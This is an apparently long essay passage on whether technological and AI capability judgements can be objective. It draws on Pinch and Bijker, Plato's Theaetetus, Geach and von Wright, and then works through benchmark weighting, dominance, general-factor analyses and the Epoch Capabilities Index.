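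On the most radical reading, a technology's working is nothing more than its acceptance. The philosopher Brey (2005) describes social constructivism as reducing the "alleged properties" of artefacts to the actions and interpretations of social groups. This would make technology far more dependent on its evaluators than the crane and ant example suggested. It also undermines the original thesis, because if working and acceptance are the same, neither can result from the other.

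Pinch and Bijker discuss a version of this difficulty raised by the sociologist Michael Mulkay, who thought it easy to show that the social meaning of television varies with its setting, but much harder to show that what counts as a *working* television set does too. They reply that groups disagreed about the content of the high-wheeler itself, since their interpretations led to physically different bicycles. This shows that interpretations affect what people build next, but not that the speed or safety of an existing bicycle depends on which group is judging it.

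Pinch and Bijker's own treatment of advertising depends on this distinction. The makers of the Facile, a bicycle with a front wheel of 40 or 42 inches, promised "almost absolute safety". Pinch and Bijker call this a rhetorical move, because engineers knew that the bicycle's height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. If a bicycle were safe whenever people accepted it as safe, a persuasive enough advertisement would have made the claim true. Pinch and Bijker claim only that a controversy can end when groups *see* a problem as solved, even if nobody has solved it in the ordinary sense.

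Klein and Kleinman describe artefacts as "underdetermined" enough that several designs are always possible, so a different one could have emerged. Air tyres and sprung frames, for example, both reduced vibration. But this doesn't mean that any design would work. An introduction to the sociologist Bruno Latour makes this point on behalf of actor-network theory, which treats objects as well as people as taking part in the making of technology. People can interpret a car engine as they please, but their interpretation won't make it deliver 100 miles per gallon.

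### Progress without a ladder

If a different design could have won, the winner may not have been an improvement. In *The Evolution of Technology*, the historian George Basalla uses neither biological necessity nor technological progress to explain how societies select some inventions and pass over others. His examples include the waterwheel, the steam engine and the transistor. On this account, a society's adoption of the steam engine is not evidence of technological progress.

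Brey (2008) discusses Basalla's theory as one of three prominent evolutionary theories of technology, and asks whether they treat design as a blind process, a purposeful activity or a mixture of the two. The answer affects what progress can mean, because a blind process has no goal to get closer to, unlike a designer trying to build a faster bicycle.

One can leave progress out of the explanation without denying that it occurs. A sceptic might accept progress only when comparing how well similar technologies from the same period and culture serve a stated goal. On this view, air tyres were progress for racing cyclists of the 1890s who wanted speed, and there is no further question of whether they were progress as such. This is a careful form of the claim that superiority is local.

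However, whether a technology works seems to depend mostly on the stated goal. A waterwheel and a steam engine can both turn a shaft, and we can compare their power in watts even if they come from different centuries and the waterwheel's builders didn't know the unit. Period and culture more plausibly limit judgments about the *value* of extra power, since a miller with a small harvest to grind may have no use for it.

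### Whose acceptance counts?

Another criticism is that the method leaves some people out. Brey (1997), in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, reports that constructivists accused many philosophers, including the political theorist Langdon Winner, of assuming technological determinism, roughly the view that technology develops by a logic of its own. Winner countered in 1993 that constructivists study where technologies come from and neglect their effects on people. He also asked who decides which social groups are relevant, since a technology can affect people who never had a say in it.

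Pinch and Bijker have a partial answer, because they counted women and stone-throwers among the groups relevant to the bicycle. But in the later summary of their method, a group is relevant when its members explicitly give the artefact a meaning, and researchers are meant to look for people who mention the artefact in the same way. They can easily miss people who left no record. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* also questions the concept of relevant groups, and whether the approach deals adequately with conflicts between them.

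Brey still sees a use for constructivist studies. They can show how a technology's later effects correspond to decisions people made while developing it, which would help in studying the consequences that Winner cared about. His objection still matters for the thesis about working, because "everyone accepted it" may mean only that everyone the researcher counted accepted it.

### A bridge that everyone accepted

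Suppose a town builds a bridge to carry 40 tonnes. The engineers approve it, hauliers use it and the residents are proud of it. Nobody objects, including people a researcher might have overlooked. But because of a faulty weld, the bridge can carry only 25 tonnes. For three years nothing heavier than 20 tonnes crosses, and then the bridge collapses under a 30-tonne lorry.

The constructivist approach works well here as a rule of method. The bridge could never carry 40 tonnes, so its strength can't explain the town's confidence in it. We have to look at inspections, paperwork and the builder's reputation, which would also explain the town's confidence in a sound bridge. A historian who studied only sound bridges might never notice how little that confidence depended on the welds.

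People stopped accepting the bridge because it fell, which counts against the claim that working *consists* in acceptance. That claim implies that the bridge worked perfectly until they changed their minds. The constructivist can answer that people still have to interpret the collapse. An inquiry has to decide whether to blame the weld, the lorry or the rating, and the parties may bargain over the result. That is often true, and an inquiry can settle on the wrong answer. But if it blames the driver and the town rebuilds the bridge with the same faulty weld, the next 30-tonne lorry will bring down the new bridge too.

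Philosophers of technology including Peter Kroes, Maarten Franssen, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas argue that technical artefacts have a *dual nature*, which preserves what is right on both sides. An artefact is a physical structure with a function that depends on human intentions. We couldn't tell from the steel alone that the bridge is for lorries. If a film crew had built it to collapse on cue, the same collapse would have been a success.

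A malfunction therefore depends on both intentions and structure. People's intentions determine what the bridge is supposed to do, and its structure determines whether it can do it. So before the bridge fell, one person could call it defective because it couldn't carry the 40 tonnes its designers intended, and another could call it adequate because it could carry all the traffic that used it. Both would be right, regardless of what the town believed about the weld.

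Acceptance matters more when a technology needs people's cooperation. Suppose the weld is sound but the residents distrust the bridge and refuse to cross. The bridge is then useless to them, though it can still hold 40 tonnes because its strength doesn't depend on their trust. Paper money depends on acceptance even more. A banknote that no one will take can't buy anything, however well it is printed, so the radical thesis is close to the truth for money.

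## Can a standard made by people yield an objective verdict?

People decide what bridges are for, so whether a bridge is good seems to depend on them, even though the strength of its welds does not depend on what they believe. Plato's *Theaetetus* (fourth century BC, translated by Harold North Fowler in 1921) examines an extreme version of the idea that goodness depends on people, in which nobody's judgement can be wrong.

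### Man, pig and baboon

Theaetetus, a young mathematician, proposes that knowledge is perception. Socrates connects this with Protagoras's saying that man is the measure of all things, and explains the saying with a wind that feels cold to one person and not to another. Protagoras would say that the wind is cold for the person who feels cold and not for the other, without asking whether it is cold in itself. On this view every judgement is relative to the individual who makes it, whereas modern sceptics usually treat judgements as relative to humanity as a whole.

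In Plato's dialogue, Socrates's first objection, partly a joke, is to ask why Protagoras did not begin his book by declaring a pig or a dog-faced baboon the measure of all things, since they have sensations too. Socrates says Protagoras would then be no wiser than a tadpole, and his pupils would have no reason to pay him. Chappell and Verde (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, take the serious point to be that if all perceptions are true, there is no reason to rank an animal's below a human's. Socrates then imagines Protagoras objecting that this argument plays to the crowd and relies on plausibility, which no geometer would accept as proof.

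The complaint is fair, because the objection shows only that "man" needs a justification, not that the doctrine is false. If having sensations makes something a measure, then pigs are measures too. A sceptic about human superiority can accept that, but it is awkward for Protagoras, who charged high fees for making people wiser.

Protagoras's fuller defence, which Socrates also supplies, separates wisdom from truth. Food tastes bitter to a sick man and pleasant to a healthy one, and neither is mistaken. But the healthy man's condition is better, and a doctor can bring it about with drugs, as a teacher improves a pupil with words. In Plato's version, the new appearances are better than the old ones "but in no wise truer". Keeling (2020), in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, points out that this distinction also answers the tadpole objection. Protagoras holds that everyone's beliefs are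 equally true, not that everyone is equally wise, and a tadpole isn't wise because it can't improve anyone's condition.

Socrates also argues that the doctrine refutes itself. Many people believe that some beliefs are false. If all beliefs are true, theirs is too, so some beliefs are false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars still dispute whether this argument is valid. Protagoras might reply that his opponents' belief is true only *for them*. A sceptic who says that all verdicts are local could likewise say that this verdict is local, but that would give the rest of us no reason to accept it.

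### The patient and the doctor

A later argument is harder to answer. A man with no medical training thinks he is about to have a fever, and his doctor thinks he is not. Socrates asks whether both will turn out to be right, so that the man becomes hot for himself but not for the doctor. Theodorus, the geometer now answering Socrates, calls this ridiculous. Plato adds that a farmer can judge better than a lyre-player whether a wine will be sweet, and a cook can judge better than an untrained guest how much the guest will enjoy the banquet. A musician can judge better than a gymnastics trainer which music will sound in tune, even to the trainer.

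A person can be wrong about what will meet a standard even when the standard is entirely their own. In the musician's case, the standard is how the music sounds to the trainer, and nobody else can hear it for him. Yet the musician knows better today than the trainer does how the music will sound to the trainer tomorrow.

Keeling argues that the argument's main target is the claim that people are always right about their own future sensations. That claim conflicts with Protagoras's account of expertise. A doctor who improves how things appear to a patient has to predict those appearances more accurately than the patient can, so some of the patient's beliefs about them must be false. Keeling reports that recent scholars rate the argument highly, including David Sedley, who calls it the "decisive knockout blow against Protagoras".

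The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests Protagoras could reply that the future is only what someone now believes it will be. A failed prediction would then be one self believing one thing on Monday and another self believing something else on Tuesday, with neither mistaken. This seems consistent, but it would make the doctor's predictions no better than anyone else's, and Protagoras needed expertise to exist because he earned his living as an expert.

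Socrates admits that it is much harder to show that people are mistaken about what they feel at this moment. If someone says which of two wines she is enjoying more, the argument gives us no grounds to correct her. The argument does apply to laws, which cities pass to gain future benefits. As Keeling reads the dialogue, Protagoras's position at this stage still lets each city determine what is just for it, but not which laws will benefit it. Laws are made entirely by people, so even this relativist accepts that people can be wrong about whether something they made will benefit them.

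### Good knives and big fleas

Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) helps to explain how a word can depend on a standard without depending on anybody's taste. Nothing is just good, he argues. It can only be a good knife, a good stomach or a good something else. Geach calls words like "good" and "big" *attributive* and words like "red" *predicative*. You can find out that a distant object is a red car by seeing that it is red while a colour-blind friend sees that it is a car. You can't find out that it is a good car by combining separate observations in this way. Similarly, if a big flea were simply a flea and big, it would be a big animal.

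Geach argues that "good" can be a description even though different qualities make a knife good and a stomach good. Some philosophers had concluded from this difference that it cannot be one. Geach compares "good" to "square" in arithmetic. We square 2 by multiplying it by 2, and 3 by multiplying it by 3, but "square" is not ambiguous, and each number has only one square. In the same way, once we know what an A is, what counts as a good A does not depend on people's tastes. Someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't yet know what "good hygrometer" means, but does know how to find out.

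Geach was arguing against moral philosophers at Oxford who thought that the main function of "good" was to commend things. But when a newspaper reports that a batsman played on a good wicket, it describes the ground without recommending it to anyone. The Oxford philosophers answered that "good" here means "what cricket fans would call good". This is close to the sceptic's view, since it turns a verdict into a report of what some group prefers. Geach objects that someone who understood cricket but didn't care about it could say what makes a wicket good for batting, whatever the fans liked. Calling someone a good burglar doesn't normally commend him either, and no group of enthusiasts decides who has a good stomach.

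*What Is an Attributive Adjective?* criticises Geach for resting his distinction on whether a phrase "splits up logically" without explaining what that means. This is a gap, but the comparison with "big" doesn't need a general theory, because we can see without one that a big flea is a small animal. A more serious limitation here is that some nouns supply no standard. Geach himself says this about "thing" and "event", and thinks it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event. "Species" may be nearly as empty. If so, asking which species is superior is like asking which event is superior, unless we specify what the species is meant to be superior at.

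### Four ways to prefer a knife

In *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright asks whether judgements about tools are objectively true or false. He imagines several people who each say that one knife is better than another.

Von Wright considers a man who is carving meat, wants smooth slices and prefers the sharper knife. He finds a causal connection between sharpness and smooth cutting, which may not hold for some materials. He also finds a logical connection between cutting more smoothly and being the better knife, but it holds only because the man wants smooth slices. Von Wright calls this want the *subjective setting* of the purpose, and it serves as a criterion. The man takes it for granted and judges only that the sharper knife will meet it. If the knife tears the meat, his value judgement was false. Someone who has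 noticed that a knife cuts more smoothly, but can't say why, is making the same kind of judgement.

A man with small hands may find that a knife with a small handle is better *for him*. His hand size is a fact, and he could be wrong about which handle helps him, so this is more than an opinion. A bystander with huge hands should agree that the small handle is better for that man. The verdict depends on who uses the knife but not on who judges it, so it isn't evaluator-relative.

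The last man just likes one knife more, perhaps because it belonged to his grandfather. Von Wright says the man is not judging anything he could be mistaken about. Von Wright calls this preference subjective, but denies that it is a judgement of instrumental goodness, because it has nothing to do with how well the knife serves its purpose.

Von Wright concludes that genuine judgements of instrumental goodness are always true or false partly because he excludes the grandson's case by definition. He has a reason to exclude it, since the grandson never claimed that his knife cuts better. He also admits that the cases can be hard to tell apart. A knife that feels pleasanter may lead its owner to cut more smoothly, and then the feel is relevant to the purpose. When someone calls one thing superior to another, we therefore have to ask whether they would withdraw the claim if a test went the other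 way, as the carver would but the grandson need not.

Von Wright also discusses vagueness, which people sometimes mistake for subjectivity. One person may call a cut smooth that a fussier person calls rough, so if a good knife is one that cuts smoothly, "a good knife" is vague too. But "smoother" is not vague in the way "smooth" is, so in this case "better" isn't vague either. This helps with rankings, which need only the comparative. A knife may also carve mutton well and pork badly. We can call it both good and not good, or call it a good mutton knife and a poor pork knife.

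### An endgame nobody can vote on

Whether a knife cuts well depends on the physical properties of steel and meat, which people did not invent. Chess is a harder test, because people invented all of it. No law of nature makes a bishop move diagonally or makes checkmate a win.

Suppose White has a king on g6 and a rook on a1. Black has only a king, in the corner on h8, and it is Black's turn. The king can move one square in any direction, which leaves g7, h7 and g8. The rules forbid it to move next to White's king, which excludes g7 and h7, so it must go to g8. White then gives checkmate by moving the rook to a8. The rook attacks the black king along the back row, so it cannot escape sideways, and White's king guards the three squares in front of it. Anyone who thinks Black could have survived is mistaken, whatever their nationality or taste, and whether or not they are human.

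Computers have extended this reasoning to all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A program starts from every possible checkmate. It marks a position as won if the player to move can deliver mate or reach a position that is lost for the opponent. It marks a position as lost if every legal move gives the opponent a won position. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws.

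The results have sometimes contradicted the experts. For more than a century, chess authorities thought that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by using a defensive position that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed by exhaustive calculation that the bishops generally win, although it can take them 66 moves. The experts had misjudged the consequences of rules that people wrote, and their agreement did not make the ending a draw.

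Players have changed the rules. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which turns some of the bishops' wins into draws. The international chess federation allowed extra moves for a few endings, including this one, then returned to fifty for all of them in 1992. So a vote can change the result of a position, but only by changing the rules of the game.

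A chess move can be good without appealing to the person who could play it. Geach makes this point to separate good moves from good actions. A father who wants his daughter to win may deliberately put his queen where she can take it. He has played a bad move and may have acted well. He can agree with a grandmaster that the move is bad and still have no reason to avoid it.

Ranking the players is less straightforward. Von Wright calls skill at chess a pure case of *technical goodness*, meaning excellence at an activity that we judge without reference to any further purpose. By contrast, we judge doctors by whether they cure the sick. If one chess player usually beats another, she is the better player of the two. But A may usually beat B, and B may usually beat C, while C usually beats A. Von Wright thinks it is a distortion to insist that "better than" must always produce an orderly ranking.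 Even when the results don't fit into a single ranking, who usually beats whom is not a matter of opinion.

### "But you chose the purpose"

The sceptic can accept everything about knives and endgames and reply that someone still had to want smooth slices or a won game. This is correct, and neither von Wright nor Geach denies it. Von Wright says that calling one knife better makes sense only relative to a purpose that someone has subjectively set. Geach thinks the only relevant answer to "Why should I?" appeals to something the person asking wants.

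Geach proposes one exception. He argues that people can avoid choosing knives or chess moves but have to choose how to act, so calling a way of acting good or bad concerns everyone. He admits that it is much harder to get from "man" to "good man" than from "knife" to "good knife", and he does not work out the details. If he is right, there is a standard for human conduct that no human can dismiss as irrelevant, though it would still not give anyone a reason to care about chess or cranes.

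Some kinds of things are defined partly by their purpose. In von Wright's example, doctors are essentially needed to cure the sick, and if they were not, medicine would be a different profession. Someone who judges doctors by their handwriting is therefore not judging them as doctors. But the standard still depends on people's choice to have doctors, which they make because they want to get well.

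### When the value is inside the word

A stronger reply is that with some words we cannot first choose a standard and then simply measure. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. When we call someone courageous, for example, we say that she faced danger and that this was to her credit. Calling behaviour intelligent likewise describes it and treats it as desirable. They conclude that anyone who defines or measures intelligence builds values into the boundaries of the concept and the method of measurement.

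Their evidence comes from definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that rivals human intelligence across many kinds of task. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance at most economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee, while other definitions leave out physical tasks. Many definitions measure how well a system achieves its goals, whatever they are. A definition could instead include the ability to tell which goals are worth pursuing, and a machine that skillfully filled the world with paperclips would then seem rather unintelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that values should shape definitions of intelligence, and they don't regard these choices as errors. They think people disagree about the definition because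 their values conflict.

They are persuasive about definitions. No experiment could settle whether making coffee ought to count as part of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar point, that choosing between measures of AGI takes evaluative and institutional judgement as well as evidence about what systems can do. But the results needn't be equally open to dispute. People who disagree about whether the coffee test is a good one can still agree that a machine has failed it.

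Whether the sceptic can go further depends on whether we can separate the description in a thick concept from the evaluation. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) tries to do this for its own proposal. It admits that the label "True Intelligence" is evaluative, since it implies that other systems lack the real thing, but claims that the five architectural conditions behind the label are not. That may be true of each condition, if people can check for it without approving of it. The claim is less convincing for the list as a whole, because we still need a reason why these five conditions deserve the label.

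Some philosophers doubt that we can make the separation at all. Brave acts may have nothing in common except what makes us admire them. If so, someone who didn't see the point of courage couldn't tell which new acts to call courageous. Geach's spectator, however, only has to understand what batsmen want from a wicket, without wanting it himself. An outsider could similarly learn to apply "intelligent" as we do without sharing our admiration for intelligence. This would make our use of the word predictable, but it wouldn't show that we apply it to the right things.

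Using a test score instead of a definition doesn't avoid the problem. Von Wright distinguishes tests whose results logically bear on how good someone is at an activity from tests that only measure symptoms of it. A runner's time over a distance is a criterion of how well he runs, while measurements of his body are symptoms that can mislead. Von Wright notes that people dispute which kind of test an intelligence test is. If it is a criterion, as in the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is what the tests test, then the higher scorer is more intelligent by definition, and the verdict is objective but adds nothing to the score. If the test is only a symptom, the score can be wrong about someone's intelligence. But then we need an idea of intelligence that doesn't come from the test, and that idea depends on the values that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe.

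### Stating the values

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova argues that some scientific claims contain values and can still be objective. Her main example is research on well-being, another thick concept. She calls a claim *mixed* if it is empirical but the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. Surveys can test the mixed claim "Long commutes reduce well-being", but only after someone has decided what it means for a life to go well.

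Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making such claims, since research that avoided every judgement about what is good for people would no longer be about well-being. She asks researchers to identify and state the value assumptions in their measures, check whether people dispute them and, if so, let those concerned challenge them.

Suppose one team measures commuters' satisfaction with their lives and another measures their moods during the day. Commuters might do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If both teams reported only "well-being", they would seem to contradict each other. If they state their definitions, both results can be true, and critics know that the disagreement is about what makes a life go well. If commuters do badly on both measures, that disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion.

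This kind of objectivity stops researchers from presenting a value judgement as though they had discovered it in the data. It depends on a human point of view, though, and doesn't show that the values are correct, since everyone consulted may share a prejudice and someone has to decide whom to consult. Sociologists of technology had the same difficulty deciding which groups were relevant to the bicycle. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also ask people to make their value assumptions explicit, mainly because they want a fairer and more democratic way of deciding which kinds of AI to build. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which people score AI systems, as "made, not found". It still rejects relativism, and recommends that evaluators make their assumptions explicit and put results in context.

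*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of the AI benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. If nobody has written down a benchmark's definition, critics can still check the scores, but they can't easily challenge the definition.

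### Where the sceptic's argument breaks

Step 3 of the sceptic's argument was that a verdict holds only for those who chose the criterion. If "holds" means "is true", the two-bishops ending is a counterexample. People wrote all the rules that make this ending a win, yet the best players misjudged it for over a century. The players could not have been mistaken if the rules' human origin made the verdict a matter of opinion.

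If "holds" means "gives someone a reason to care", the sceptic is right. The father who gives away his queen isn't confused about chess, and people who don't share a criterion's purpose aren't bound by it. Because intelligence is a thick concept, someone who rejects the values behind a definition of it can also accept every score and still decline to call the top scorer the most intelligent.

But the part of the argument that survives applies to anyone without the relevant interest, human or not. Many people have no interest in chess, and the value of an endgame gives them no more reason to act than it gives a pig. An alien who learned the rules and wanted to win would have good reason to keep the two bishops. Likewise, any creature that needed to lift something heavy would have a reason to care which crane could do it.

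## Can one system be more capable overall when each is better at something?

Comparing how much two cranes can lift involves only one criterion. Calling one AI system more capable than another usually means combining results on many tasks, so someone has to decide how much each task counts.

### How weights pick a winner

Suppose system A scores 0.9 on coding and 0.3 on translation, while system B scores 0.5 on coding and 0.6 on translation. Their averages are 0.6 and 0.55, so A comes first. But an average gives each task a weight of one half, and we could have chosen other weights. If coding has weight *w* and translation has the rest, the totals are

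A: 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.6*w*

B: 0.5*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) = 0.6 − 0.1*w*

A's total is higher only when 0.7*w* is more than 0.3, so coding's weight must exceed 3/7, or about 43%. A software firm would probably give coding more weight than that, and a publisher of foreign novels would give it less. They can agree on all four scores and still choose different systems.

Even with equal weights, the ranking can depend on how each task is scored. Suppose someone doubles the length of the coding test by adding questions that neither system can answer. The coding scores fall to 0.45 and 0.25, and the averages become 0.375 for A and 0.425 for B. B now leads, although neither system has changed any of its answers. The extra questions halved the gap between the two on coding, which had the same effect as halving coding's weight.

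### The part of a ranking that needs no weights

If A scores at least as high as B on every task, A's weighted total is at least as high as B's under any non-negative weights, because each task adds at least as much to A's total as to B's. But if B scores higher on even one task, B's total is higher when that task gets all the weight. This can happen even if every task must have some weight, because we can still give nearly all of it to the task where B scores higher.

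One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion considered and better on at least one. If a third system, C, scores 0.4 on coding and 0.2 on translation, both A and B dominate it, so C comes last whatever the weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so dominance doesn't rank them. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a *partial order* because it can leave some pairs unranked. Dominance also doesn't rank the Boeing 747 and the albatross, because the aircraft is faster and the bird turns more tightly.

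Dominance also avoids the unanswerable coding questions, since it depends only on which system scored higher on each task. But it still depends on which tasks we consider, and it becomes rarer as the list grows. Adding a task can end one system's dominance over another, but it can't make a system dominate a rival that already beats it on some task. If two evenly matched systems had independent results on ten tasks, with no ties, the chance that one would dominate the other is 1 in 512.

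### Strange intelligence

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objected to graphs that show intelligence rising along a single line from a small animal to a genius, as though it were a sound level in decibels. He argued that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

His comparison is more apt than he may have intended, because a sound level in decibels is also a weighted total. Everyday noise meters combine many frequencies into one figure, usually giving low ones less weight because human ears are less sensitive to them. With different weights, a deep hum that measured lower than a whistle can measure higher. The figure is still useful to people who want to protect their hearing.

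In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more detailed case against ranking intelligence on a single line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Getting one number would require sorting a great many goals and environments into types and giving each type a weight. They argue that if Model X assigned a system an intelligence of 3.56, there would always be a Model Y that was about as plausible and gave a very different result.

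They also doubt that human ability is a principled standard for these weights. People can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of our plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a *strange intelligence*, one that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns we don't see in people. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no person would, but they deny that this alone shows it is far less intelligent than we are, since we fall for optical illusions. They also wouldn't infer broad ability from a high IQ test score.

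The claim about Model Y is stronger than the arithmetic supports. Whenever neither system dominates, some weights will reverse the ranking, but those weights may not be plausible. Suppose a chess program scores 1 on chess and 0 on 99 other tasks, while a person scores 0.2 on chess and 0.5 on everything else. The program comes first only if chess gets more than 38% of the total weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. Their argument is much stronger for systems whose strengths are more evenly balanced, such as A and B. They also think any attempt at an unbiased weighting will either fail or produce several equally plausible results. That would apply to the formal proposal to cover every computable environment and give the simpler ones more weight.

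Kelly's word "meaningless" is also too strong because definitions of superhuman intelligence can make sense even if intelligence has many dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that did so would be more capable overall, and no single scale would be needed to show it. Nick Bostrom's later definition of superintelligence requires superiority only in "virtually all domains of interest", so someone still has to decide which domains are of interest and which failures to excuse. People disagree about whether anyone will build a machine that meets either definition.

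### When scores rise together

Weights matter less when the same systems do well on most tasks. Suppose a newer system, D, scores 0.95 on coding and 0.5 on translation. D dominates A. It doesn't dominate B, which is still better at translation, but it has a higher overall score than B whenever coding gets more than 2/11 (about 18%) of the weight. Across all possible coding weights from 0 to 1, D beats B over about 82% of the range, while A beats B over only about 57%.

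AI systems look more like D and B than like A and B. Epoch AI, a research organisation tracking AI progress, measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for such correlations, since they say a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak.

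Part of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Deciding whether a 2026 model is more capable than a 2022 model doesn't require a careful choice of weights. But people argue mostly about models released within a few months of each other, and the correlations are less reassuring for those.

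### Extracting a general factor

Psychologists have debated the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single variable, general intelligence or *g*, explained this pattern.

One common method for extracting such a factor first puts the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. It then finds the weighted total that varies most across test-takers. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights alone would increase the spread. This total is the *first principal component*, and its strength is the share of all the variation in scores that it accounts for. Factor analysis in the strict sense is a closely related method that models only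 the variation the tests have in common.

For two tests with a positive correlation *r*, the first principal component accounts for a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance in standardized scores. A correlation of 0.8 gives 90%. But two unrelated tests still give 50%, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests there were.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied this method to 19 language models with scores on the same five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40 to 60% in typical studies of people. Its weights on the five benchmarks were all between 0.44 and 0.46, so this "general factor" was almost the same as a plain average of the standardised scores.

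Krakauer then removed the tendency of later models to do better at everything, and the share fell to 77%. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, the share was 64% on four benchmarks. The newest models may have been specialising, but only four of them had all the scores, far too few to establish this.

Other studies report a strong factor, but its strength varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* put the share at about half for a larger set of benchmarks. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, researchers have variously found one, two or three factors. It attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to the use of benchmark sets that are too small and too similar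 to represent all cognitive tasks.

A strong factor also does not prove that there is a single ability. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity from the claim that one capacity causes it, and notes that Godfrey Thomson explained the regularity in 1916 by supposing that different tests draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. Epoch AI draws a similar contrast for AI, between two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves and everything else improves with it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

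Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest component of its data, though that component is only borderline significant. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. They do well at tasks that require acting on a computer and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding agents.

Extraction takes the weights from the data, but those weights still depend on which tests someone chose. If three arithmetic tests correlate at 0.9 with one another and at 0.2 with a single drawing test, the first component gives each arithmetic test about three times the weight of the drawing test, so arithmetic gets about 90% of the total. With three drawing tests and one arithmetic test, drawing would get about 90% instead. A system that draws well and calculates badly could therefore come first or last on the "general"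 factor, depending on which subject the test-makers chose to test more.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken all the same tests, and old benchmarks become useless once every new model scores close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to place models on one scale despite these gaps. It borrows a technique from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

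expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together, using only the benchmark scores. If two models share no benchmark, other models that took some of each one's tests can still link them.

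A benchmark's slope affects how well it separates models, and over what range of capability. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and its expected score rises from 39% at a capability of 140 to 59% at 150. With a slope of 0.21, ARC-AGI's expected score rises from 25% to 72% over the same range. ARC-AGI separates these two levels better, but it is less useful for models much further up or down the scale.

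The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every *C* and *D* would not change its predictions. Doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every slope would not change them either. Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and a score of zero does not mean that a model has no ability.

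*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used a different scale. It set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on that scale and 15% higher on the current one. These percentages depend on where zero is set, so neither measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

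Differences between scores are more meaningful. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these intervals depend on the modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. This objection applies less to the order of the models than to the distances between them, because stretching part of the scale does not change the order.

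The order also relies on the assumption that, apart from noise, the more capable of two models will score higher on every benchmark. The formula predicts this because each model has only one capability number and every slope is positive. Systems like A and B can't fit this pattern, so the index treats part of their difference as error.

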